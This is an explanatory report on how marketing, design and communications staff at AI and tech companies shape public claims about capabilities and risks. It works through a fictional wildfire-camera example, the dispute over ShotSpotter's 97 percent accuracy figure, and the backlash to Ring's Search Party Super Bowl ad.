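# How marketing, design, documentation and communications staff at AI companies shape public understanding of capabilities and risks

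## Who writes what the public hears about an AI product

AI companies describe their products to the public in advertisements, product names, on-screen text, manuals, press statements and policy papers. Employees in marketing, sales, design, documentation, communications and public affairs, usually called non-technical staff, write or edit much of this material. Most of them neither build nor test the systems they describe. Their writing includes capability claims, which are public statements about what a product can do or how well it does it, and risk claims, which are public statements about the harm a product could do or how well the company prevents that harm. Few buyers, voters or reporters can test an AI system themselves, so their beliefs about it depend heavily on how accurately these employees report what the engineers found.

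### What each role produces

Job titles vary by company, but job postings give a fair idea of who does what at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Product marketers choose a product's audience, its central promise and the wording of the launch page. In its posting for a *Product Marketing Lead, ChatGPT*, OpenAI seeks someone who can turn complex innovation into "simple, compelling value propositions". Other marketers, such as OpenAI's *Integrated Marketing Manager, Product & Model Launches*, build the launch campaign with designers, communications staff and outside agencies. Another post in the same department, *Product Marketing Manager, Research & Safety*, covers safety. Sales staff then use the marketing claims in meetings, demonstrations and bids, most of which leave no public record.

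Interface and content designers write the words inside the product, such as buttons, warnings, error messages and the labels on results. OpenAI's *Content Designer* role covers this work for ChatGPT. Many users read nothing else about a product, so a designer's choice between "Fire" and "Possible smoke" on an alert may shape their understanding more than any manual. Technical writers produce the manuals. Anthropic has advertised for one to document its developer tools, including the coding product Claude Code and the interface through which other software calls its models. Frontier labs also publish system cards, which report a model's tests, limits and safeguards.

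Press relations staff write press releases, answer reporters and pitch stories. The duties of OpenAI's *Government Partnerships Communications Lead* include building relationships with the media and producing "customer stories" about AI in public services. According to the posting for OpenAI's *Communications Manager, Monetization*, the department's job is to explain the company's technology and its approach to safety "clearly and authentically". OpenAI also wants its *Head of Communications, Business* to produce more "high-quality, positive narratives" about the company's effect on work. A writer can do both when the results are good, but the two aims conflict when a result is bad.

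Public affairs staff address lawmakers, regulators and advocacy groups. OpenAI's *US External Affairs Associate, Global Affairs* posting includes working on briefing material about product, safety and policy topics and preparing executives for outside meetings. The head of trust and safety affairs, a more senior role at OpenAI, leads the company's public narrative on child safety, mental health and elections. All of these postings describe what a company wants from a future employee, whose actual work may differ.

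### How a test result changes on its way out

A fictional company sells cameras for spotting wildfires. Its engineers test the software on 1,000 short video clips, 200 with smoke and 800 without. The table shows how the result is passed along from the engineers' report to a newspaper.

| Document | Writer | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | Engineer | "On daytime clips from two sites in clear weather, the software flagged 188 of 200 with smoke (94%) and 96 of 800 without (12%). Not tested at night or in fog." | – |
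| Launch brief | Product marketer | "Detects 94% of smoke events in daytime field tests" | The false alarms, the weather and the number of sites are gone |
| Web page | Product marketer and designer | "Detects 94% of wildfires", with "daytime" in a footnote | Clips have become wildfires |
| Advertisement | Brand marketer and agency | "Day or night, no fire goes unseen" | The missed fires are gone, and night has come in without a test |
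| Headline | Reporter with the press release | "AI camera spots wildfires with 94% accuracy" | A detection rate has become an accuracy rate |

The headline is wrong even on the company's own data. The software judged 188 smoky clips and 704 clear ones correctly, or 892 of 1,000 (89 percent). But the more serious loss of information came earlier, in the launch brief. Suppose a fire service records 10,000 clips in a month and ten of them show smoke. If the test rates hold, it can expect about nine true alarms and about 1,200 false ones (12 percent of 9,990). Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, though a fire chief who had read only "94%" would probably have guessed that nearly all of them were.

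Most of these edits have an innocent explanation. The brief had to fit on a page, the designer had room for only a few words, and the reporter had only the release. It's possible that nobody involved before the advertisement meant to mislead anyone, and the engineer may never have seen the advertisement. A reviewer who compares each document only with the one before it will miss much of the drift, because each change is small.

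Summaries can mislead the public even when the publisher has no product to sell. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from a university institute, opens its chapter on public opinion with a page of highlights. One highlight states that experts expect generative AI to assist 80 percent of US work hours by 2030, compared with the public's estimate of 10 percent. The body of the chapter gives the experts' median as 18 percent, which is consistent with the 8.2-point gap reported elsewhere in the chapter, so anyone who read only the highlights got a forecast more than four times too high.

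The camera company's material contains faults of different kinds:

- An overclaim is stronger than the evidence the company holds: "no fire goes unseen", when the software missed 12 of 200 in the test.
- An omission leaves out a known limit, failure or condition that would change what the audience believes: the web page gives the detection rate without the false alarms.
- Framing uses words, images or comparisons to make some features stand out and others recede: the company calls the camera "Guardian" and films it above a sleeping village.

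Critics need different evidence to prove an overclaim, an omission or misleading framing. For an overclaim, they need the company's substantiation, meaning the tests or records it must hold before it makes the claim. For an omission, they need evidence that the company knew about the limit it left out. Misleading framing is the hardest to prove because every word of the message can be true, and only evidence about the audience shows whether it misled anyone. (US consumer law applies a broader test, roughly whether the whole message would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase.) "AI washing" is mostly overclaiming. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) describes it as exaggerating how much AI a product contains or how well it works.

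### Why "non-technical" is a rough label

Executives, who work outside all of these departments, often make some of the boldest public claims about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from AI experts and found that the vast majority expected much slower progress than lab leaders who warn of imminent superintelligence.

The experts may be too cautious, so this does not make the leaders' warnings overclaims. In spring 2026 the same panel forecast the longest software task an AI model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey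 closed.

Executives also change their message without help from marketing. Digiday's *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight* recounts that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Anthropic of fearmongering in 2025. In January 2026, after Nvidia had invested roughly $10 billion in Anthropic, Huang called its chatbot Claude "incredible". Engineers also make public claims about AI products. Loakman and Lin recall the Google engineer who told the press in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, a claim most of the field dismissed.

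The label also fails in the other direction, because some of the jobs it covers involve technical work. OpenAI's *Model Designer* needs taste and writing skill, but also works with researchers on how the model behaves and needs a feel for how changes in training data affect it. OpenAI's *Product Designer, GenUI* influences how the company evaluates and trains its models. Anthropic's *Technical Documentation and Content Developer* must know Python well. Many of the sales jobs are engineering jobs that involve helping customers install the product. The label therefore identifies a department but reveals little about what its members know. For any particular claim, it is more useful to ask whether the writer took part in the tests, or could at least have read the test report critically.

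### How strong the evidence of authorship is

Companies seldom disclose who wrote, changed or approved a sentence. The evidence for attributing a claim comes in three grades.

- Documented: testimony or internal documents name the department. In the camera example, this would be an email in which the marketing director strikes out the false-alarm rate.
- Inferred: no such record is public, but the kind of material suggests the department. A television advertisement is almost always the work of marketers and an agency. Its existence does not reveal whether an engineer objected or a lawyer rewrote the script.
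- Executive-only: the evidence shows an executive making the claim and nothing about who drafted it. Communications staff may have written every word, or have heard it for the first time on stage.

A firm statement about what non-technical staff did requires documented evidence of who produced the claim. When authorship is only inferred, it is reasonable to say that marketing probably produced the claim, but not that marketing knew it was wrong. A claim traced only to an executive is weak evidence about the staff, however much harm it did.

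### How the communications teams have grown

Axios' *Anthropic to rapidly expand communications team* (2025) reported that Anthropic had about 20 people in communications in May 2025, and that their head, Sasha de Marigny, planned to triple the team by the end of the year. The team handled policy, corporate, internal, product and research communications, as well as editorial work, social media and the brand. De Marigny wanted subject experts who could "spot an oversimplified explanation", and invited biologists to apply. Angelo's *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists* (2026) reported that the team had about 80 members by February 2026, and described this as a tripling over several years. Compared with Axios' count, it is a fourfold rise in nine months, though both figures are round and the two outlets may not have counted the same jobs.

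Anthropic's *Head of Product Communications* job made the news for its salary of $400,000 a year, which Angelo compares with a US average of $107,000 for a communications director. Anthropic asks for at least 15 years of experience, an ability to turn complex capabilities into "compelling stories", and an open mind toward the limitations of AI. In May, Lake (2026) found OpenAI offering up to $430,000 for its heads of business and infrastructure communications. Below these top jobs, Anthropic (2026) advertised a communications post at $255,000 for its research teams, including those that study how models work inside and how to make them behave as intended.

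Angelo reads the hiring as a defense against souring public opinion. Digiday takes a similar view of two appointments around the start of 2026, when Microsoft's AI division recruited a chief marketing officer from Pinterest and Nvidia named its first. A simpler explanation is that these companies suddenly have a lot to sell. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open roles in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs made up 31 percent of the openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier, while research accounted for 12 and 7 percent. These figures don't show how many people were hired, since a single listing can lead to ten hires or none. Even well-funded companies can have trouble filling these jobs. OpenAI's communications chief left in December 2025, and months later the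 company had still not chosen a successor. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, suggests that part of the reason may be that its executives are difficult to manage in public.

### What the public thinks of AI

In June 2026, 52 percent of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that almost the whole rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023. The overall share has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, although concern among adults under 30 climbed from 39 to 55 percent in the last two years. The larger communications teams have not visibly improved public opinion, but these figures cannot show whether they kept it from getting worse.

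*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples. All five found more negative than positive answers about AI, though the gap varied with the question's wording. Pew, which offers a middle option, found 52 percent negative and 9 percent positive, while Quinnipiac University found 55 and 34 percent. A later Quinnipiac poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86 percent favored independent safety standards for AI companies. Roser describes the 73 percent as people who "believe there is a risk", which goes a little beyond what the pollsters asked. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share of Americans who hold that view at 64 percent.

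People do not much trust the companies either. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about six in ten Americans lack confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. In a CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69 percent trusted AI developers "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users. Use has grown anyway. The same report found that 49 percent of adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and that more people said chatbots help their productivity (30 percent) than said they hurt it (5 percent). The pessimism is also partly specific to the US. Stanford HAI reports that across 30 countries in 2025, 59 percent of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, although 52 percent said the products made them nervous.

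Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public. In the spring 2026 panel, 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When Pew asked about society over the same period and included "equally positive and negative" as a choice, only 16 percent of adults said positive. Comparing groups within one survey is therefore safer than relying on either group's percentage alone. Pew data from 2024, which Stanford HAI reprints, show wider gaps on particular subjects. For example, 73 percent of experts and 23 percent of the public expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs. Loakman and Lin found that 83 percent of the public and 46 percent of practitioners were negative about AI's present impact, but they recruited a small, mostly European sample through mailing lists and social media. Many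 experts also earn their living from AI, so their optimism is not a neutral standard for judging public opinion.

On capabilities, the public expected slower progress than the experts did. Asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success, the median expert on the panel said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the idea that marketing has given people an inflated view of AI in general. They are much weaker evidence about calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a particular system is. Someone who thinks AI is bad for society and slow to improve can still believe that a certain camera catches 94 percent of wildfires.

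## ShotSpotter's 97 percent accuracy claim

ShotSpotter is a gunshot detector that police departments pay for by subscription. Its maker, also called ShotSpotter until it became SoundThinking in 2023, describes the system as 97 percent accurate, a claim much like the wildfire camera's 94 percent. When officials in Chicago and New York reviewed what police had found after the alerts, they could tie only 8 to 20 percent of the alerts to a shooting or another gun crime. Both figures are arithmetically sound, but they differ because police find no proof either way after most alerts. The company counts those alerts as correct, while many of its critics count them as false.

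### How the detector works

The company mounts microphones on buildings and lamp posts, about 25 per square mile in the parts of San Francisco that had them in 2017. Each microphone records the moment at which a loud, sudden sound arrives. Sound travels at about 340 meters per second, so if a bang reaches microphone A half a second before microphone B, its source must be about 170 meters closer to A. In general:

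distance to B − distance to A = speed of sound × (arrival time at B − arrival time at A)

The points that satisfy this equation lie on a curve called a hyperbola. Another pair of microphones gives another curve, and the sound came from where the curves cross. The method needs at least three microphones, and extra ones reduce the error. Paul Greene, the company's lead forensic analyst, told an Indiana jury that with five microphones the system would probably place a shot within ten meters, according to a ruling that ShotSpotter attached to a 2021 defamation complaint.

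Arrival times show where a noise came from but not what made it, so software estimates the probability that it was gunfire and screens out likely fireworks and helicopters. An employee listens to each remaining recording, looks at a picture of the sound wave and decides whether to alert the police, usually within a minute of the shot. A Minnesota ruling in the same complaint describes the training for this job as one or two weeks beside an experienced colleague. According to the Associated Press, the company's confidential manual has reviewers look for a wave shaped like "a sideways Christmas tree".

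ShotSpotter can miss a gunshot or send police to a noise that was not one. SoundThinking's *Disclaimer* lists buildings, foliage, traffic noise and small-caliber guns among the reasons it may miss a shot. The Associated Press' *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence* gives fireworks and backfiring cars as examples of sounds it can mistake for gunfire.

### What Greene told the court

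In 2017 Greene testified in San Francisco at the trial of Michael Reed, whom prosecutors accused of shooting at a car full of people. The defense asked about the 80 percent accuracy that the company guaranteed its customers at the time. Greene said the company's "sales and marketing department, not our engineers" had come up with the figure, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *Courtroom testimony reveals accuracy of SF gunshot sensors a 'marketing' ploy* (2017). Greene added that the company had to give customers a number, and that the dot on the map was "simply a starting point". Nobody had retested the neighborhood's 46 microphones since they were installed, despite new buildings and taller trees. Ralph Clark, the chief executive, told the newspaper that the 80 percent was "basically our subscription warranty" and that the system usually did far better.

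The guarantee was narrower than the word "accuracy" suggests. Greene had defined it for the Indiana jury as detecting at least 80 percent of detectable outdoor gunfire and placing it within 25 meters. It covered missed and misplaced shots, but not false alerts from sounds such as firecrackers.

Marketing staff may have had some evidence for the number. Three Chicago community groups, Brighton Park Neighborhood Council, Lucy Parsons Labs, and Organized Communities Against Deportations, looked into its origin for their *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2021). The only study they found behind it was a 1999 field trial in Redwood City, California. Researchers fired test shots and counted how many the system identified, but did not try to measure how often other noises triggered it.

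### The company's reply

In July 2021, the news outlet VICE brought up Greene's testimony again in an article that accused ShotSpotter of altering evidence for the police. ShotSpotter (2021) replied the next day that VICE had "falsely twisted the words" of the company's expert to suggest that marketing or sales had produced its accuracy rates, and that "nothing could be further from the truth". The company said the system had been 97 percent accurate for real-time detections across all customers in 2019 and 2020, a figure "derived directly from police department reports". It explained that it promised 90 percent in its contracts because customers "expect and deserve" a minimum. It also said that it had tested the system to make sure its descriptions of the system's performance were correct, and that it trained and tested every reviewer.

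Sam Klepper, then ShotSpotter's senior vice president for marketing and product strategy, gave VICE a more careful account. He said marketing and sales had "appropriate input" on the guarantees, while the accuracy rates came from "detections that we record". The ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client* reprinted his account.

The company is right that Greene was talking about something else. Greene's 2017 testimony was about a guarantee, so it cannot be evidence of who produced a performance figure for 2019 and 2020. EFF, a digital rights group, was among the critics who ignored this difference, telling its readers that "many of ShotSpotter's claims of accuracy are generated by marketers, not engineers". VICE also had to correct another part of its article, about the location of a shot in a Chicago murder case, after it saw the court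 records.

Three percentages are easy to confuse here:

| Figure | What it is | What it covers | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | The contract guarantee Greene discussed in 2017 | Detectable outdoor gunfire that the system finds and places within 25 meters | Sales and marketing, according to Greene |
| 90% | The contract guarantee the company cited in 2021 | Outdoor gunfire that the company detects, classifies and reports to police | Marketing and sales had "input", according to Klepper |
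| 97% | A statement about past performance, first for 2019 and 2020 | Incidents across all police customers, less the errors that customers reported | Customers' reports, which the company analyzed |

There is documented evidence that non-technical staff set the 80 percent figure, but the evidence on the 97 percent figure concerns only the data behind it. Neither Klepper nor the press release identifies who decided to call the result "accuracy". The release probably came from communications staff, since its media contact worked for an outside agency, Trident DMG. It also included the bolder claim that the company's forensic evidence for trials was "100% reliable". The company's own disclaimer describes the analysis of gunfire recordings as "complex and not comprehensive" and advises users to check it against shell casings and witnesses.

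In a June letter to four members of Congress, SoundThinking (2024) presented the 90 percent guarantee as a minimum that its system comfortably exceeded, with an "actual accuracy rate" of 97 percent. A month later, the company told New York City's comptroller that it had met the 90 percent requirement there "a majority of the time", and enclosed a list of its monthly results and the sums it had paid back. The system evidently fell short in some months in the company's largest city, and a national average can hide such shortfalls.

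### One set of alerts, several percentages

Suppose the system sends 1,000 alerts. Police report 30 of them to the company as errors, confirm 130 as shootings and find no conclusive evidence either way for the other 840.

- Alerts that nobody reported as errors: 970 of 1,000, or 97 percent.
- Alerts that police confirmed as shootings: 130 of 1,000, or 13 percent.
- Confirmed shootings among the alerts with a known outcome: 130 of 160, or 81 percent.

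The last figure would be reliable only if the 160 settled alerts resembled the other 840. They probably don't, because a real shooting often leaves casings or a victim, while a firework seldom leaves anything that would prove the alert wrong.

A fire chief or police chief wants to know what share of the alerts were real. If *s* is the share of the 840 that were gunfire, the answer is (130 + 840*s*) ÷ 1,000. That is 97 percent if all 840 were gunfire, 55 percent if half were, and 13 percent if none were. The police records in the example contain no information about *s*, so both headline figures depend on assumptions about it.

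A more candid web page could say that police reported errors in 3 percent of alerts and confirmed shootings in 13 percent. This would take little more space, and an engineer with a right to approve the page might have asked for it. Even attentive readers have struggled with the company's wording. The lawyers for the Chicago groups took the 97 percent as the rate at which the system identifies gunshots, and called the company's claim of 0.5 percent false positives "mystifying" in light of the police records. The company's complaint cites a University of Cincinnati finding that 95 percent of residents considered ShotSpotter an effective way to fight crime, but that finding does not show what residents thought the 97 percent meant.

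The figure also excludes missed shots that nobody reports. A missed shot produces no alert, so it is not among the 1,000, and it lowers the figure only if police hear of it some other way and report it. Clark told the Examiner that customers do report what the company calls "missed gunshots". If they report 20 in the example, the company's figure becomes 970 of 1,020, or 95 percent. If the system also missed 200 shots that nobody reported, the figure stays at 95 percent, although the true rate could be no better than 970 of 1,220, or 80 percent.

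The company's own marketing makes that many unreported misses plausible. On its website, SoundThinking says that 80 to 85 percent of gunfire is not reported to 911. If that is true, police will seldom learn of a shot that the microphones missed. But the statistic is itself shaky. It goes back to a 2016 study by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac, who used ShotSpotter's alerts as their record of gunfire and compared them with 911 calls. Every false alert would therefore look like an unreported shooting, and Carr and Doleac warned that there was no reliable evidence on how many alerts were false.

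### What the reviews counted

The MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law group, did the research for the Chicago groups' brief. The research was not neutral, since the brief supported a murder defendant who wanted the judge to examine ShotSpotter's reliability, but its method was simple and open to checking. Chicago's emergency office records every police dispatch, with a code for what officers found. The center's lawyers obtained the records of 46,743 dispatches that began with a ShotSpotter alert between July 2019 and mid-April 2021. Officers recorded no incident involving a gun in 41,470 of them (88.7 percent) and filed no case report in 40,012 (85.6 percent). They recorded a gun-related incident in 5,114 (10.9 percent), some of which involved only illegal possession. For the following year, the center's *Research Findings* puts the share without evidence of a gun crime at 90.4 percent.

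Chicago's inspector general, who had no client in the case, reached a similar result in August 2021. The office studied alerts from January 2020 through May 2021, using data from the police and the emergency office. *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* (Matthews, Murray and Dean, 2022) reports that 45,620 of the 50,176 alerts led to no evidence of a gun crime, which leaves 4,556, or 9.1 percent. The two Chicago studies overlap by more than 15 months and share a source of data, so they amount to little more than one finding. The inspector general also complained that police record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis" of the technology, according to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*.

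The New York City Comptroller's June 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* compared ShotSpotter alerts from eight sampled months in 2022 and 2023 with the police department's own records of their outcomes. Police counted an alert as a confirmed shooting if they had physical evidence, video, a victim, an arrest or a witness, including someone who called 911. By that standard, ASIS International reports, between 80 and 92 percent of the alerts in each month were not confirmed shootings. In June 2023, for example, police answered 940 alerts. They confirmed 13 percent as shootings, could not confirm 82 percent and judged 5 percent unfounded.

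The only review that supports the 97 percent claim is by Edgeworth, a consulting firm that ShotSpotter hired. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* puts the rate at 97.69 percent. Edgeworth Analytics (2022) explains that ShotSpotter gathers information from its clients about possible errors, decides whether each one was an error and adds it to a list. Edgeworth then audited those data and ShotSpotter's analysis of them. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, and a paid auditor can do it honestly, but a false alert that no client reported would be missing from the list Edgeworth audited.

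*Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* (2021), by Edgeworth Analytics, considered this problem. Some police departments report errors far more often than others, and if many errors went unreported, the diligent departments should have lower accuracy rates. Edgeworth said that the rate did not seem to depend on how readily clients reported errors. That offers some reassurance about clients who neglect to report errors, but much less about alerts where even a diligent officer finds nothing at the scene and so has no error to report.

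On its website, the company answers a question about whether ShotSpotter or any customer has ever tested the system for false alerts. It cites Edgeworth's 0.5 percent false positive rate and describes no test. In answer to a question about the low rates of evidence in Chicago, the company says critics overlook the system's "greatest use: saving lives", and credits the system with helping police find 125 wounded people in the city who survived. If the number is right, it is a strong reason to want the system, but it doesn't show how many alerts are false.

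The company's record in court doesn't settle whether the 97 percent figure is accurate either. In its 2021 reply, the company cited 190 cases in which judges had admitted its evidence, and the judge in Reed's case let Greene testify. But these judges had to decide whether a jury could hear the evidence, not what share of a city's alerts were false. Several of the rulings relied on how well established the location method is, and a Sacramento judge remarked that the speed of sound "is not new".

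Matthews and colleagues, a computer scientist and two software testers, want independent tests under realistic conditions, like those that makers of medical devices and aircraft software already carry out. Testers could fire guns at known times and places, set off other loud noises, and count missed gunshots and false alarms. Chicago police accepted the system without any live-fire testing, according to a letter from a ShotSpotter vice president that the community groups quoted. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, concludes that the company's accuracy claims have no legitimate scientific basis.

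### Alerts that leave no evidence

SoundThinking's main objection to the Chicago and New York figures is that police can find no evidence of a shooting even when someone has fired a gun. Its letter to the comptroller pointed out that revolvers do not eject their casings, that people who fire from cars may drive away with the casings inside, and that wounded people and witnesses often avoid the police. The company enclosed recordings of what it called obvious gunfire, taken from alerts that police had never confirmed. Because the company chose the recordings, they can show that some unconfirmed alerts were real but not how many.

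Edgeworth produced better evidence for the objection. It looked at 911 calls in Chicago that reported a person shot, and found that officers had entered a gun-related code for only 49 percent of them. The share was the same in districts with and without ShotSpotter. Some of the callers must have been wrong, but surely not half. Officers enter the code when they leave the scene, and nobody updates it if a victim turns up at a hospital an hour later. The MacArthur figures therefore understate real shootings, and the center's term "unfounded" goes beyond its evidence.

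The size of the understatement can be roughly estimated. If false alerts never lead police to a gun crime, then the share of alerts with gun evidence equals the share that were real multiplied by the chance that police record evidence at a real shooting. In Chicago, 10.9 percent of alerts had gun evidence. If that chance is 49 percent, Edgeworth's figure, about 22 percent of alerts were real. But a shot that hits nobody leaves less evidence than one that does, so the chance should be lower. At 25 percent, about 44 percent of alerts were real. For 97 percent to be real, police would have to record evidence at only one real shooting in nine. The company has not shown that the rate is this low, though it is possible, since many shootings happen at night and the median visit that ended with nothing to report lasted 12 minutes, including travel.

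The objection also works against the company. The 97 percent figure counts an alert as correct if no one complains, but a lack of complaints doesn't prove an alert correct any more than a lack of evidence proves it false. The objection also doesn't apply to the 5 percent of alerts in June 2023 that New York police judged unfounded, which is ten times the false positive rate the company advertises. One month in one city can't disprove a national average, but it raises the question of whether police report all the errors they find to the company.

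### What cities have decided

Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, ended the city's ShotSpotter contract in 2024. He had called the system unreliable and blamed it in part for the police killing of 13-year-old Adam Toledo, according to Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*. The article's writer, who led a federally funded study of ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City, thought the evidence supported the mayor. In May 2026 the sociologist Rob Vargas published a map of crime in Chicago since the cancellation. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* criticizes the map for having no peer review, no published method and no seasonal adjustment, though Matthews and colleagues had asked the company for much the same rigor.

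Less than a week after the comptroller's audit, New York Mayor Eric Adams called ShotSpotter "an amazing tool", and the police department disputed that confirmed shootings were a fair measure of it. San Francisco reviews its system regularly and held a hearing on it in September 2024. SoundThinking's *San Francisco's Biannual Audit of ShotSpotter Technology* recommends this process to other cities. Detroit's contract was in dispute in May 2026, when the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) published a brief arguing that the money would do more good in community anti-violence programs.

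In its letter to Congress, the company said that it had more than 170 cities and towns as customers, that far more had renewed than left, and that no city had declined to renew because the technology had breached its "technical warranty guarantees". The last claim may well be true, but it is narrow because the guarantee that Greene described did not cover false alarms. Matthews and colleagues cite news reports that the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, and the police in Troy, New York, gave up the system in 2011 and 2012 because of false alarms.

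## Ring's Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party

Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, makes video doorbells and home security cameras. On February 8, 2026, it ran a Super Bowl ad for Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for lost dogs in recordings from a neighborhood's cameras. The ad made no claim as easy to dispute as ShotSpotter's 97 percent, and viewers liked it in several tests. But within four days, amid an outcry about surveillance, Ring canceled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, a company that sells license-plate readers to the police.

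### What viewers saw

The ad lasted 30 seconds and cost $8 million, according to journalist David Pogue's *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*. A young girl and her father look for their missing dog while Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder and chief executive, narrates. He says that posting a dog's photo in the Ring app "starts outdoor cameras looking for a match". About halfway through, blue rings spread out from the houses of a suburb. In another shot, a box forms around a dog, with the words "Milo Match". 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet* quotes the closing appeal to "be a hero in your neighborhood".

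The only number in the narration is that Search Party had reunited "more than a dog a day" with its family. This is consistent with Siminoff's statement to Pogue that the feature had found over 100 dogs in its first 90 days. In an article announcing the feature's expansion, Amazon said that people had made more than a million reports of lost or found pets in the app the previous year, or about 2,700 a day. The comparison is rough because those reports include cats and found animals, but Search Party evidently helps in only a tiny share of cases. Ring's count supports the claim in the ad, but a viewer who had just watched Milo come home could easily have guessed that the feature worked more often.

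### How Search Party works

When someone posts about a missing dog, Ring's software searches the saved recordings of nearby outdoor cameras for an animal of similar breed, size, fur pattern and markings. If it finds a possible match, it alerts the camera's owner rather than the dog's owner, as GeekWire explained two days after the Super Bowl. The camera's owner sees the dog's picture beside the clip and can send the clip, contact the dog's owner or do nothing. The search ends after a few hours unless the dog's owner renews it. Just before the game, Ring began letting people without a Ring camera start a search.

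Search Party is on by default for eligible cameras, and owners who object have to turn it off in the app's Control Center. Owners decide whether to share a clip, but Ring does not ask them before the software searches their recordings, and people who walk past the camera have no say in the search or the sharing.

Amazon's article doesn't mention that Search Party is on by default. It refers to "participating" cameras, which suggests that owners volunteered, and stresses that owners choose case by case what to share. Even careful readers got confused. *The "Search Party" Backfire* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal, says the software scans "opted-in" cameras, then explains in the next sentence that Ring enrolls users automatically.

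Ring's help page gives more information than the ad about Search Party's errors, at least for wildfires, which the feature also detects. *Keeping your community safe with Search Party* warns that the cameras can miss real fires and report ones that don't exist. It has no such warning about dogs and says only that a camera has spotted what "might be" the missing one. That is reasonable, since a mistaken match for a dog takes up only a minute or two of a neighbor's time.

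### From the broadcast to the end of the Flock deal

Ring had announced Search Party in September 2025 and launched it in October. That month, Ring and Flock announced plans to link Flock's software to Community Requests, a different Ring feature. Police use Community Requests to ask camera owners for video of a crime, and owners choose which clips, if any, to send. According to Pogue, the feature involves no AI, and Flock would have verified and logged the requests. Flock says it never shares footage with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, but local police departments can and do. *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, notes that Search Party had no connection to Flock.

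Within a day of the game, people were discussing the ad and Flock together. PeakMetrics' *How Ring's Super Bowl LX Ad Sparked a Privacy Firestorm*, a case study by a company that monitors social media for brands, found that Flock made up 22.9 percent of the conversation about Ring on the Monday after the game, and the ad made up 21 percent. The digital rights group EFF published its criticism on Tuesday, and its phrase "surveillance nightmare" spread through the press. On Wednesday Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Amazon's chief executive about facial recognition in Ring doorbells, citing coverage of the ad (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

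Ring and Flock ended the plan on Thursday, February 12, but gave different reasons. Ring (2026) said the integration would need "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". It called the cancellation a joint decision and added that no customer videos had ever gone to Flock. Flock Safety's *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026) attributed the decision to conversations with customers, public officials and community groups about "accountability, transparency, and lawful use". Both reasons may be true. Ring's statement does not mention the ad, but the cancellation came four days after the Super Bowl, which suggests the ad influenced it. Markey's statement on February 13 linked the decision to the public backlash, but the senator had no inside knowledge of it.

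### What Ring ruled out

Ring's responses to the fear that Search Party could look for people varied in strength. GeekWire reported Ring's position that the feature was "not designed to process human biometrics", meaning bodily measurements, such as those of a face, that identify a person. Ring spokesperson Emma Daniels made the stronger claim that it was "not capable" of this, according to *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry* (Janjevic, 2026). Ring also said that Community Requests does not include Search Party footage.

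These risk claims may all be accurate, but they concern one feature as it stood in February 2026. Ring had recently introduced another, Familiar Faces, which lets owners register pictures of friends and family so that their own camera can recognize them. Critics worried that Ring would combine this face recognition with Search Party's ability to search many people's cameras for a dog. A description of what Search Party does now can't settle whether Ring will do so.

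In early October 2025, Siminoff emailed all of Ring's employees about the launch. 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs* published parts of the email after the backlash began. Siminoff wrote that Ring had built the foundation of Search Party "first for finding dogs", and that it was now possible to imagine the company managing to "zero out crime in neighborhoods". In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*, Ring replied that the email was about the long-term potential of many features together and that "no single feature" was meant to eliminate crime. It added that Siminoff writes such emails knowing they may become public.

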